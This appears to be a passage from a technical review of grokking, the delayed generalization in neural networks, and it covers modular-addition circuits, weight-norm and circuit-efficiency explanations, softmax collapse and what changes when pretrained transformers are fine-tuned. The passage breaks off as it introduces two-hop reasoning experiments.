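# Grokking and delayed generalization when fine-tuning pretrained transformers

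## What grokking is and what changes when the model is already pretrained

In grokking, a neural network reaches near-perfect accuracy on its training examples while still failing on held-out ones, and only much later, often quite suddenly, begins to get those right too. Researchers at OpenAI reported the effect in January 2022 in very small networks trained from random weights. They took the name from a verb in Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land* that roughly means to understand something thoroughly.

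Training a large language model has two stages. In pretraining, by far the larger stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous amount of general text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset, or on a reward for good answers. Most of the detailed knowledge about grokking comes from networks with no pretraining, and it is not obvious that grokking also occurs in fine-tuning, where the model has already learned a great deal that it can use on the task.

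A network's weights are its adjustable numbers. Training computes the loss, a single number that measures the network's error on some examples, and changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each such change is a step, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Memorization means fitting the training examples one by one, without a rule that covers unseen examples. Generalization means getting unseen examples right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the difference with addition modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after division by 5. Suppose the training set holds three sums: 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table that stores these sums and a network that has learned to add modulo 5 both get all three right, so the training examples alone can't distinguish them. On 2 + 4, which is not in the training set, the table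 has no answer, while the network correctly gives 1.

In research on the inner workings of neural networks, a circuit is a set of weights and activations (the intermediate values a network computes) that together carry out an identifiable computation. A generalizing circuit computes answers by a rule that also works on unseen examples.

### The discovery

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on equations of the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ stood for a fixed operation such as division modulo 97. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network saw some entries in the operation's table during training and had to fill in the rest.

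In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half of the table barely moved until about 100,000 steps, and it took nearly a million to catch up. This run did not use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly towards zero at every step. In other runs, weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed to generalize.

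The time the network needed to generalize depended heavily on the size of the training set. On a table of permutations of five objects, when the network trained on 25 to 30% of the entries, removing one more percentage point increased the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. With much larger training sets, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. On the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorized its examples but never generalized within the training budget, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

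### A circuit for addition modulo 113

Power and colleagues saw training and test accuracy diverge and then converge, but the accuracy curves didn't show what the network was computing in between. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked that out in full for one network in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, and their experiment has become the reference case. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and a weight decay of 1. Every step used the whole training set, so each step was one epoch. The network soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on the remaining pairs until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them climbed to nearly 100%.

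The rule it had found is easiest to picture as a clock face with 113 marks. To add a and b, turn the hand by a marks and then by b marks; the wrapping-round takes care of itself. The network does this with sines and cosines, and on several clocks that run at different speeds. At speed k the number a becomes the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113. The computation has three steps:

1. The embedding, the layer that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies the cosine and sine of w·a and of w·b.
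2. The middle of the network multiplies these together to obtain the cosine and sine of the combined angle, through the school identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and its counterpart for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)) and adds up the results over all the speeds. The answer with the highest total wins.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five speeds, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Take 100 + 20, which is 120, or 7 modulo 113. For the candidate c = 7, the quantity a + b − c is exactly 113, a whole number of turns on every clock, so each cosine equals 1 and the total is 5. Now try a wrong candidate, c = 112, which leaves 8. At speed 14 the cosine is 0.998, hardly different from the right answer. But speed 35 gives −0.990, and the other three give about 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418, for a total of roughly 1.4. A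 single clock would leave the two candidates almost tied, and five clocks separate them widely. (The real network gives the speeds somewhat unequal weight.)

To test whether the network uses the waves they had found in it, the researchers deleted parts of its activations. The output layer reads the five speeds along ten directions, one sine and one cosine for each speed. Deleting those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random among the 113 answers. Keeping the ten directions and deleting everything else halved the loss. These results are strong evidence that this circuit, and little else, produces the answers.

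Because they knew the finished circuit, they could look for it in earlier snapshots of the same run, using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the waves at the five speeds are kept in the network's output. It falls as the circuit improves, even while the rest of the network still obscures the circuit's effect on the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing only those waves. As long as the network relies on memorized answers, removing the waves raises this loss only slightly, so a rising excluded loss means that even the training answers have come to depend on the circuit.

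| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat and low | flat and high | rises | begins to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

Both ordinary loss curves stayed flat for about 8,000 epochs while the generalizing circuit formed. Test accuracy jumped only later, during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorized answers that had been interfering. Memorization ended by about epoch 1,400 in all five runs with different random seeds, but the timing of the later phases varied.

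When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% of the pairs or more, the delay disappeared, but the networks still learned the same trigonometric algorithm. This matters for pretrained models because it means that a generalizing circuit at the end of training is not evidence that grokking occurred. With only 10 or 20% of the pairs, the networks had not generalized after 40,000 epochs.

### Measuring the delay

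The grokking delay needs an accuracy threshold, α, which researchers commonly set at 99%. Let t_train(α) be the first step at which training accuracy reaches α, and t_test(α) the first step at which held-out accuracy does. Then

delay = t_test(α) − t_train(α).

Manir and Rupa (2026) use this definition for addition modulo 97 in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*. In their baseline run, training accuracy passed the threshold at step 1,000 and test accuracy at step 33,000, a delay of 32,000 steps. Zhao prefers the ratio of the two times, here 33, which makes runs of different lengths easier to compare. Either number is unreliable if it comes from a single run. Manir and Rupa also trained the same two-layer network with five random seeds. One seed did not generalize within 400,000 steps, and the delays for the others ranged from 20,000 to 210,000 steps. Their average excludes the failed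 seed because it has no measured delay.

How one defines the end of memorization makes little difference. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) compares the usual 99% accuracy mark with a threshold on the training loss and finds that the two differ by a median of 80 steps. The held-out threshold needs more care. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) set it at 98%, below their 99% threshold for training, because held-out accuracy in some networks stayed just above 98% for many epochs before catching up, and they did not want to count that as grokking. They also set negative delays to zero, since zero means immediate generalization.

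The formula alone would therefore wave through a run whose held-out accuracy was already 97% when training accuracy saturated and then crept up to 99% over the next 50,000 steps. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, observe that the definition in the literature is loose, and that researchers find a run more "grokking-like" when the time gap is longer, training accuracy is closer to perfect and the jump is sharper. With the starting level of held-out performance added, that gives four tests for any reported case:

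- Saturated training accuracy. The model must have fitted its training data almost perfectly. A plateau at 80% does not count.
- Poor held-out performance at that time. The natural comparison is with random guessing or, for a pretrained model, with its score before fine-tuning. "Poor" leaves some room: Manir and Rupa describe a test accuracy of 19.9% as near chance, though blind guessing among 97 answers would score about 1%.
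- A long delay, relative to the time that memorization took.
- An abrupt rise. Accuracy can exaggerate this. As Zhao points out, the probability that a model gives to the correct answer may climb from 0.01 to 0.45 on every example without a single answer changing, if some wrong answer stays slightly ahead. A smooth loss curve under a sudden accuracy curve suggests that the metric supplied part of the drama.

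### Three patterns that resemble grokking

Double descent is a curve of test error that falls, rises and then falls again. In its standard form the horizontal axis is the number of parameters, so each point is a separately trained network and the curve doesn't show any network changing during training. Double descent can also occur over training time, where it can coincide with grokking. In the division run of Power and colleagues, the validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before its second descent. But grokking is defined by the delay between the training and test curves rather than by the shape of the test curve, and test accuracy in a grokking run can stay flat near zero until it rises.

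A long plateau followed by a sudden drop in loss can also occur without memorization. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence, modulo 17, using a new batch of random sequences at every step. Because almost every example was new, training and test loss were nearly the same, yet the loss still plateaued and then dropped suddenly. During the plateau, the network had solved only an easy part of the task (copying the first number), but its attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier inputs to use, was already moving gradually towards the right pattern. Hidden progress before a jump is therefore not specific to grokking. Nanda and colleagues also saw sudden improvements, with no gap between training and test loss, when they trained a network on fresh examples of five-digit addition. Grokking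 appeared when they restricted the training data to 700 examples.

In fine-tuning, the pattern most likely to be mistaken for grokking is slow improvement after saturation, where test performance is already respectable and keeps rising after training accuracy has hit its ceiling. This is post-saturation generalization in the broad sense, and it may be useful and worth explaining, but Zhao warns against calling every late gain grokking. A model that goes from 70% to 78% on held-out questions during extra epochs may have refined what it could already do. Those two scores are not evidence that it replaced memorized answers with a rule.

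### Whether the phenomenon matters in practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that grokking deserves the attention it gets. They class it with double descent as an "edge case", a surprising behaviour that hardly ever occurs when people train models for practical use. The clear examples come from small algorithmic datasets, and the effect weakens as the data grow. Attempts to produce it in realistic settings had failed by the time they wrote. Researchers who obtained it on other kinds of data had to make the initial weights artificially large; *Omnigrok* (2022), which reports it for images, film reviews and molecules, describes the setup as slightly non-standard and the effect as relatively weak.

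They conclude from this that an explanation that covers only grokking is worth about as much as the solution to a puzzle. They illustrate the danger with a joke theory that the number of weights that round to a prime number tracks test performance in a grokking run. The theory is accurate, but nobody could build on it. They recommend using phenomena like grokking to stress-test broad theories of how networks learn. They answer the objection that no one can know in advance which theories will prove useful by saying that a noisy estimate of usefulness is still better than a random one.

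The rarity claim is an empirical one from mid-2025, and a fine-tuning run that passed all four tests under settings people actually use could overturn it. The other point seems right either way. An explanation of why a one-layer network takes 10,000 epochs to learn addition is valuable mainly if it also predicts something about networks it was not designed to explain, and a pretrained language model is about as demanding a case as one could choose.

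### Starting from a pretrained model

The network in the addition experiment started with random weights and had to learn its circuit from scratch, whereas a pretrained model already contains circuits. A well-studied example is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads together find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. If fine-tuning needs a computation that the model can already perform, or can assemble from parts it has, held-out accuracy may rise along with training accuracy, without a delay.

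A pretrained model's size could also make delayed generalization more likely. Song and Ye treat grokking as a race between memorization and generalization. They timed how long small transformers took to generalize on modular division, and how long the same networks took to memorize an equal amount of data with random labels, which have no rule to learn. Small networks generalized without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the whole training set. Larger networks memorize a fixed dataset faster, and consistent delays began at around the size where memorization became as fast as generalization. Language models are very large relative to a typical fine-tuning set, which speeds up memorization, but pretraining may also speed up generalization, so either could happen first.

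It is also less clear what "memorized" means when the model is already pretrained. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) uses the base model's loss to show that some sequences in a fine-tuning set are nearly learned before fine-tuning starts, while others start at a higher loss and take longer to learn. Test results are harder to interpret too. In modular addition, the held-out pairs are the missing entries of a finite table, but a held-out question in natural language may differ in kind from the training questions, or its answer may have appeared in the pretraining text.

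The fine-tuning method is a further complication. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; with a rank of 8, B and A together hold 65,536. Any weight decay then acts only on the addition and pulls the model back towards its pretrained state. LoRA can also make evidence about pretraining harder to interpret. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) criticizes an earlier study for testing its models only after LoRA fine-tuning, which made it unclear which stage had produced the effect.

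The first of three questions about a fine-tuned model that seems to grok is whether there is a delay at all, by the four tests. Researchers can answer this from the accuracy curves if they recorded both from the start and kept training well past memorization.

Training and test curves are not enough to show whether a model has switched from a circuit that stores answers to one that implements a rule. Someone has to look inside the model. That was possible for modular addition partly because the task was clean. In a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the online post that preceded the 2023 paper, Nanda says that people often overrate the work and that a small model on a tidy algorithmic task was unusually easy to interpret. For most fine-tuning tasks, nobody knows in advance what the generalizing circuit should look like.

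Similar curves can have different causes, as *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) stresses. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extreme case, a linear network that cannot memorize its training sample but whose test error still stays well above its training error for a long time, until both drop abruptly. If a delay can arise there without memorization, a delay in a fine-tuned language model may be unrelated to the slow cleanup that Nanda and colleagues observed in a small model. The only way to find out is to change the suspected cause experimentally and see whether the delay changes.

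## Weight norm and other explanations of the delay

A network that has memorized its training set has a loss close to zero, so it has almost no training error left to correct. In a grokking run, its weights still keep changing until it generalizes, and an explanation of the delay has to identify what changes them. The best-known explanation is weight decay, acting through the weight norm, which measures the overall size of the weights as the square root of the sum of their squares.

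A large network can fit a small training set in many ways. According to this account, training first reaches a memorizing solution with large weights. Weight decay then keeps shrinking the weights, and whenever this starts to worsen the fit to a training example, the loss rises and training restores the fit. The network therefore moves through solutions that all fit the training data but have smaller and smaller norms. If the rule can be represented with a smaller norm than the memorized answers, this process leads to the generalizing solution, and the delay is the time it takes to get there.

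### Training and test loss at a fixed norm

*Omnigrok* measures how training and test loss depend on the weight norm. It trains a network at each of many fixed norms, rescaling the weights to the chosen norm after every step, and plots the final losses against the norm. The training loss curve is L-shaped, high when the norm is very small and near zero from some norm upwards. The test loss curve is U-shaped, with its lowest point in a middle band called the "Goldilocks zone". A network whose norm is above that band can fit the training data perfectly and still have a high test loss, and the training loss does nothing to bring the norm down.

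Weight decay shrinks the weight norm. If nothing else changes the norm, it falls exponentially, w(t) = w₀e^(−λt), where λ is the weight decay and t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Reaching the norm w_c at which the network generalizes then takes t = ln(w₀/w_c)/λ, so halving the weight decay doubles the delay. In the supporting experiment, a small "student" network was trained to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random "teacher" from 100 examples. When the student started with weights twice the usual size, the time to fit the training data did not depend on the weight decay, but the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it. Without weight decay, this student never generalized. A student that started with weights half the usual size generalized quickly at every weight decay setting.

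The weight-norm explanation needs a further step for modular arithmetic, because networks grok there from weights of ordinary size. *Omnigrok* attributes this to how the network represents the numbers. The later layers have to handle roughly p² separate cases if the numbers modulo p are represented randomly, but only about p if the representation is orderly. A norm that suits the random representation is therefore too large for the orderly one. In these runs, the norm rose during memorization and later fell below its starting value. When the researchers held it at a small constant value throughout, the delay almost disappeared. This result is stronger evidence than any comparison of training curves, because the researchers changed the suspected cause directly.

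### The decay timescale

The optimizer in most transformer training is AdamW, which makes two changes to the weights θ at each step:

θ ← θ − ηλθ − ηg.

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, λ is the weight decay, and g is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) after AdamW has rescaled it. Suppose that the network has memorized everything and g is negligible. Each step then multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, and after t steps the weights have shrunk by the factor

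(1 − ηλ)^t ≈ e^(−ηλt).

The natural unit of time is therefore the decay timescale, 1/(ηλ). With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, common settings in grokking experiments, each step multiplies the weights by 0.999 and the timescale is 1,000 steps. About 37% of the original size remains after 1,000 steps, and about 2% after 4,000. Shrinking the norm to a tenth takes ln 10 ≈ 2.3 timescales, or 2,300 steps. Lowering either the weight decay to 0.1 or the learning rate to 0.0001 makes all of these times ten times longer, since only the product of the two matters.

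This is a reference point, because real weights do not decay so freely. The network still has to fit its training data, so the gradient counteracts decay in the weights the network needs. AdamW also divides each gradient by its recent size, so even a tiny gradient can cause a sizeable step.

### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains why the generalizing solution should have smaller weights, starting from how the loss depends on the network's confidence. A network gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for this kind of task, is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability. It keeps falling as the correct logit grows relative to the others, even when every answer is already right. Larger logits normally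 require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes, so training settles where the benefit of larger logits balances the penalty on larger weights.

Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small norm. Suppose a memorizing circuit needs a norm of 30 to reach certain logits and a generalizing circuit needs 15. If the penalty is half the squared norm, it is 450 for the memorizing circuit and about 112 for the generalizing one, so training can lower the total penalty by strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the other. A delay also requires that the efficient circuit forms more slowly. In a simulation with two lookup tables of adjustable strength, they got the typical grokking curves only when the generalizing table was both more efficient and slower to learn. The delay vanished when the two tables were learned at the same speed, and the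 test loss never fell when the memorizing table was more efficient.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. A rule that covers unseen examples needs the same parameter norm to fit 1,000 examples as 10,000, whereas memorization needs more for each new example it stores. Memorization should therefore need less norm on very small datasets, and the two should need the same norm at some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues tested this on modular addition by training networks that used only one kind of circuit. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorized, needed a larger norm to produce the same logits. Networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric circuit needed the same norm at every dataset size.

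The theory also made the untested prediction that a network should go back to memorizing if it continues training on too little data. Varma and colleagues trained a network on the whole addition table until it was perfect, then continued training on a small subset of it. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell from near-perfect to nearly zero. The drop was sharp, and the subset size at which it occurred did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. The theory requires this, because weight decay changes how strongly a large norm is penalized but not the relative efficiency of the circuits. They named this effect ungrokking. It is the closest thing in this line of work to a fine-tuning experiment, and it is a warning because the network lost a rule it had fully learned without ever seeing a contradictory example.

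Near the critical size, the theory allows for a mixture. Of 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended in a late transition to middling test accuracy, which was 83% in the run that the researchers show in detail. Many others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of epochs before generalizing fully.

The theory assumes that the generalizing circuit is learned slowly but does not explain why. Varma and colleagues also point out that a sharp transition depends on having two clearly separate groups of circuits. Language models have many circuits that contribute different things and probably vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. If the same competition takes place among them, gradual improvement should be at least as common as a jump.

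### A formula for the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, try to predict the length of the delay. Write V for the squared weight norm, V_mem for its value at memorization and V_post for its value after generalization. Their law is

delay = Θ((1/γ) · ln(V_mem / V_post)),

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor" and γ is the rate at which the optimizer shrinks V. They take γ to be ηλ for plain gradient descent and at least ηλ for AdamW.

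The proof assumes that solutions with zero training loss exist, that the network's output is almost linear in its weights near those solutions, and that the learning rate is small relative to the weight decay and the curvature of the loss. The optimizer must also reach a large-norm memorizing solution before weight decay prevents it, and the generalizing solution must have a smaller norm. The formal condition for linearity requires a width far above 2,000, but their transformer has a width of 128. They rely instead on the observation that V fell almost perfectly exponentially.

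For addition modulo 97 with a learning rate of 0.001 and half the table as training data, they swept the weight decay and trained ten networks at each setting. Because V is a squared quantity, free decay shrinks it at the rate 2ηλ, which gives a simple comparison:

| Weight decay | Networks that generalized | V at memorization | V afterwards | Free-decay time (steps) | Measured delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
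| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 9,700 | 12,100 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 10,272 | 970 | 3,900 | 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 6,225 | 568 | 2,400 | 2,100 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,648 | 266 | 1,150 | 990 |

The close agreement is less impressive than it looks because V_post can only be measured after the network has generalized. The comparison therefore mainly confirms that the norm falls at about the expected speed before then. A fairer test is their method for estimating, at the moment of memorization, how long the delay will be. Those estimates were off by 35% on average over 60 seeds.

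The factor of two also affects the interpretation of their measurements. In another set of runs at a weight decay of 1, V shrank at a fitted rate of 0.0014 per step. Truong and colleagues compare this with ηλ = 0.001 and conclude that AdamW speeds up the contraction. But the contraction was slower than the free-decay rate for a squared norm, 0.002, as one would expect if the gradient was counteracting the decay of weights that the network needed.

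Two of their other results fit the law badly. Reducing the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 should have made generalization take 20 times as long, but the time rose from 840 steps to about 100,000, a factor of roughly 120. When they replaced addition modulo 97 with multiplication, the delay became 3.5 times as long. They attribute this to a larger norm ratio, but the logarithm of the ratio rose by only about a fifth. Something besides the shrinking norm must set the delay in these cases.

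### Model size

Song and Ye base their prediction on how long generalization and memorization each take, without using the weight norm. They measure these times in epochs, as T_gen and T_mem respectively, using random labels for T_mem.

They express the amount of data in bits. Each random label from a vocabulary of V symbols takes log₂V bits to store, and by their measurements a transformer of their type can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. The fraction f of the network's capacity that a dataset fills is then the number of bits in the data divided by 0.785P, where P is the number of parameters. For division modulo p, with half the table as training data, the two times roughly follow

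T_gen = 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^(−0.452) · P^(−1.11)

T_mem = 2.94 · e^(15.5f).

For p = 97, the training set holds about 30,900 bits. A network with 100,000 parameters would need about 1,300 epochs to memorize the set and 290 to generalize, so it learns the rule first and shows no delay. With a million parameters, memorization takes about 5 epochs and generalization 22, so the network memorizes first. The two formulas give equal times near 150,000 parameters.

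Across ten primes, the measured crossing point correlated almost perfectly with the network size at which consistent grokking began (rank correlation 0.988), although grokking began at sizes about 32% below the crossing point. This offset changed with the training settings, so the method needs recalibration for each new setup. When extended beyond the data behind them, the formulas have no crossing for primes above about 168, which would mean that no network of any size groks consistently on those primes. Song and Ye found five cases of consistent grokking above that limit, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

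The formulas also predict that grokking occurs only within a range of network sizes. As the network grows, memorization time levels off at about three epochs while generalization time keeps falling, so the two curves cross a second time. For p = 97, the upper limit would be somewhat under 6 million parameters. That figure is an extrapolation, and the formulas come from small transformers trained from scratch, but the prediction is a reason not to assume that a very large pretrained model must memorize first.

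### Grokking while the norm rises

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that many experiments have found a correlation between weight norm and grokking, but that the causal relationship remains unclear. Networks can grok without weight decay, which is the clearest difficulty for a causal explanation. Power and colleagues saw this in their original division run, and *Omnigrok*'s example with molecules used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete for this reason. They suggest that gradient descent itself may favour small or simple solutions, and that weight decay adds to this effect.

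Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, give a different explanation for both the delay and the usual need for weight decay. After a network has fitted its training data, it can lower the loss without changing any answers by multiplying all its logits by the same number. With two possible answers, doubling the correct logit's lead from 5 to 10 reduces the loss from 0.0067 to 0.000045. In many networks, enlarging all the weights has this effect, and Prieto and colleagues found that after memorization the gradient points largely in that direction. Training then mostly increases the network's confidence and does very little to find a better solution.

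Eventually this is limited by the precision of computer arithmetic. Standard 32-bit numbers carry about seven decimal digits, so adding something smaller than roughly 10⁻⁷ to 1 leaves exactly 1. If the correct logit exceeds the others by 25, each of the others adds only around 10⁻¹¹ to the softmax sum and is lost in rounding. The loss and the correct answer's part of the gradient then become exactly zero, and learning stalls. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. In networks trained on modular addition without weight decay, test accuracy sometimes began to rise, then stopped rising when the collapse began. With 64-bit arithmetic, it stopped later.

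They tested the explanation with two changes to training. One replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits, which prevents the rounding errors. Networks that had been stuck at chance level then grokked without any weight decay, and their weight norm increased substantially while they did so. The other change removes from each gradient the part that points along the current weights:

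g⊥ = g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ.

This leaves only the part that changes the direction of the weights. A transformer trained this way on modular subtraction reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial period of overfitting.

The result with the rising norm shows that grokking does not require a falling norm, but weight decay can still matter. On this view, weight decay helps by pulling the weights back along the same direction in which the loss pushes them outwards. Once the two balance, the rest of the gradient can improve the solution, and the delay is the time it takes to reach that balance. This also explains why shallow networks trained with squared error grok without weight decay. Squared error penalizes logits that are too large, which prevents runaway growth.

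In Mehendale and Chopra's *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), a network with one hidden layer, trained on squared error, generalized after about 12,700 steps with no weight decay and after 13,400 with a weight decay of 0.1.

### Lazy and rich training

Other explanations concern the features a network computes internally. In lazy training, the weights move so little that these features hardly change, and the network learns only how to combine its initial features, whereas in rich training it learns new ones. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that a network groks when it first fits the training data lazily and only later learns features that generalize. They name three conditions: the initial features are poorly suited to the task, the dataset is large enough for eventual generalization but too small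 for test loss to follow training loss from the start, and the network begins in the lazy regime.

Experiments by Kumar and colleagues, reviewed in *Position* (2025), support the proposal. Methods that move a network out of the lazy regime, such as starting with smaller weights or scaling down its output, also remove the delay. The proposal is also compatible with the norm account. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase that leads to the lazy solution, followed by a slow phase in which the norm shrinks while the network continues to fit the data.

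For transformers, however, the evidence is weaker than it first appeared. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) examines the usual way to make a network lazier, multiplying its output by a constant α. With squared error and plain gradient descent, a larger α makes the gradients larger by about α², so researchers divide the learning rate by α² to compensate. With AdamW, which already cancels most changes in gradient size, this correction also slows weight decay. Doubling α cuts the learning rate to a quarter, and because AdamW multiplies weight decay by the learning rate, the decay timescale becomes four times as long. The resulting slower transition can be mistaken for an effect of laziness.

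When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, the trend reversed, and larger values of α gave faster generalization. They also found that the network's features changed considerably throughout training, including early on. Their experiments cover only small transformers on modular addition, so they do not refute the lazy-to-rich account for the shallow networks and squared-error losses where it originated. But they leave much less reason to apply it to transformers without further tests.

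### Too much weight decay, and other constraints

Manir and Rupa found that weight decay works only within a narrow range. If shrinking weights were all that mattered, more decay should always mean earlier generalization. In the sweep by Truong and colleagues, networks failed to generalize at both high and low weight decay. At a weight decay of 2, only three of ten networks generalized, after more than 40,000 steps, and at 5 none did. The decay was so strong that the networks never built up a large-norm memorizing solution. None generalized at 0.01 or below either, but those runs lasted 15,000 steps, and the decay timescale at 0.01 is 100,000 steps. The runs ended long before weight decay could have had much effect, so the failures at low weight decay do not count against the norm account.

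Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, studied a different norm, that of the hidden vectors (the lists of numbers that each layer passes on). Some transformers that grok quickly rescale each hidden vector to length 1. The study tested every on/off combination of this rescaling and three other settings: weight decay, normalization of the output layer's weights, and a larger multiplier on the logits. Each of the 16 combinations was run ten times on addition modulo 113.

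With weight decay alone, two of ten networks generalized within 50,000 epochs, at an average of 44,100. When rescaling was added, all ten generalized, at 4,500. No network generalized with rescaling but without both weight decay and a normalized output layer. Neither rescaling nor weight decay was required, however. Without rescaling, all ten networks generalized at an average of 9,420 epochs when the other three settings were on. Without weight decay, all ten generalized after about 1,240 epochs with rescaled vectors, a normalized output layer and the larger multiplier.

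The experiment rescales hidden vectors but does not constrain the total weight norm, so it neither confirms nor refutes *Omnigrok*. Hampton and colleagues add that they cannot separate the effect of the vectors' geometry from that of the logits' size. But the fastest combinations fit the explanation of Prieto and colleagues, since unit-length vectors and a normalized output layer keep the logits from growing without limit.

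Some researchers have proposed that grokking is driven by a pressure towards simplicity, seen in a fall in the effective rank of the weight matrices, which is roughly the number of independent directions a matrix substantially uses. Effective rank does fall in grokking runs, and Mehendale and Chopra asked whether it falls before or after generalization. Their one-layer transformers all memorized addition modulo 97 within 250 steps but reached 95% test accuracy anywhere between step 6,500 and step 21,000. Effective rank fell most sharply about 900 steps after a model reached 95%, however long that took. The fall usually began when test accuracy was already rising.

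Timing alone cannot establish cause, so they also limited the rank from the start of training. The trained network needs only about 13 directions in the matrix that feeds its middle layer. Capping that matrix at 32 directions did not change the average time to generalization, and tighter caps made generalization slower and less reliable. Capping the embedding matrix prevented generalization in 15 of 20 runs. They imposed each cap by writing the matrix as a product of two thinner ones. This changes the speed of training by itself, so they compared each capped network with one that had the same form but no cap. In their simpler model, a comparison with an ordinary network would have made the caps appear to speed up grokking. The results support treating rank compression as a sign that a network has learned the rule, but give no reason to expect the low rank of a LoRA update to make generalization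 happen sooner.

### How much of the norm account is left

The best-supported claim is that, with weight decay, training tends to end with the more efficient circuit, and the amount of data determines which circuit that is. Varma and colleagues predicted ungrokking from this before they observed it, and none of the later findings contradicts it.

The account is much worse at predicting when generalization happens. All the transformers that Mehendale and Chopra trained with a weight decay of 1 had the same decay timescale of 1,000 steps, so by step 4,000 only 2% of their initial weights was left. Yet they generalized at very different times, between about 6,500 and 21,000 steps into training. The decay of the initial weights cannot explain this spread. More likely, the generalizing circuit takes a variable time to form, which the efficiency theory does not explain.

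The timescale can rule out weight decay as a cause. In a tenth of a timescale, decay by itself shrinks a weight by only about 10%, far too little to erase a memorized solution. If a model improves late in a run that short, something else must be the cause. In a run of many timescales, weight decay is a plausible cause, which can be tested by repeating the run with a different weight decay value and checking whether the improvement happens at a different time.

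## Two-hop reasoning in transformers trained from scratch

Most of the runs described so far were on modular arithmetic, where a short formula gives every answer. A language model also has to store many arbitrary facts and combine them. If it has stored the facts that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, it should be able to give the year Barack's wife was born. Earlier studies found that language models often store both facts but fail to combine them unless they write out the intermediate step, and that larger models had the same problem.

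Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested whether a transformer can learn to combine facts in a single forward pass (one run through its layers, with no written reasoning). It could, but only after training far beyond memorization. This extended grokking from arithmetic tables to a task that language models are expected to do.

### An artificial world of facts

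An atomic fact is a single stored relation, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle". A two-hop fact follows from two atomic facts that share an entity, called the bridge entity, which is Michelle in this example. Wang and colleagues invented a world of 2,000 entities and 200 types of relation. Each entity has 20 randomly chosen relations, each pointing to another random entity, which makes 40,000 atomic facts. Every entity and every relation is one token, so a two-hop question is three tokens long, made up of a head entity h and two relations, r₁ and r₂. The network has to predict the entity at the end of the chain.

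The training data contain all 40,000 atomic facts. But 2,000 of them, chosen at random, appear only on their own, while the other 38,000 also appear inside two-hop training examples. This allows two tests:

- The in-distribution test uses new two-hop facts built from the 38,000.
- The out-of-distribution test uses two-hop facts built from the 2,000, which the network has never had to combine with anything.

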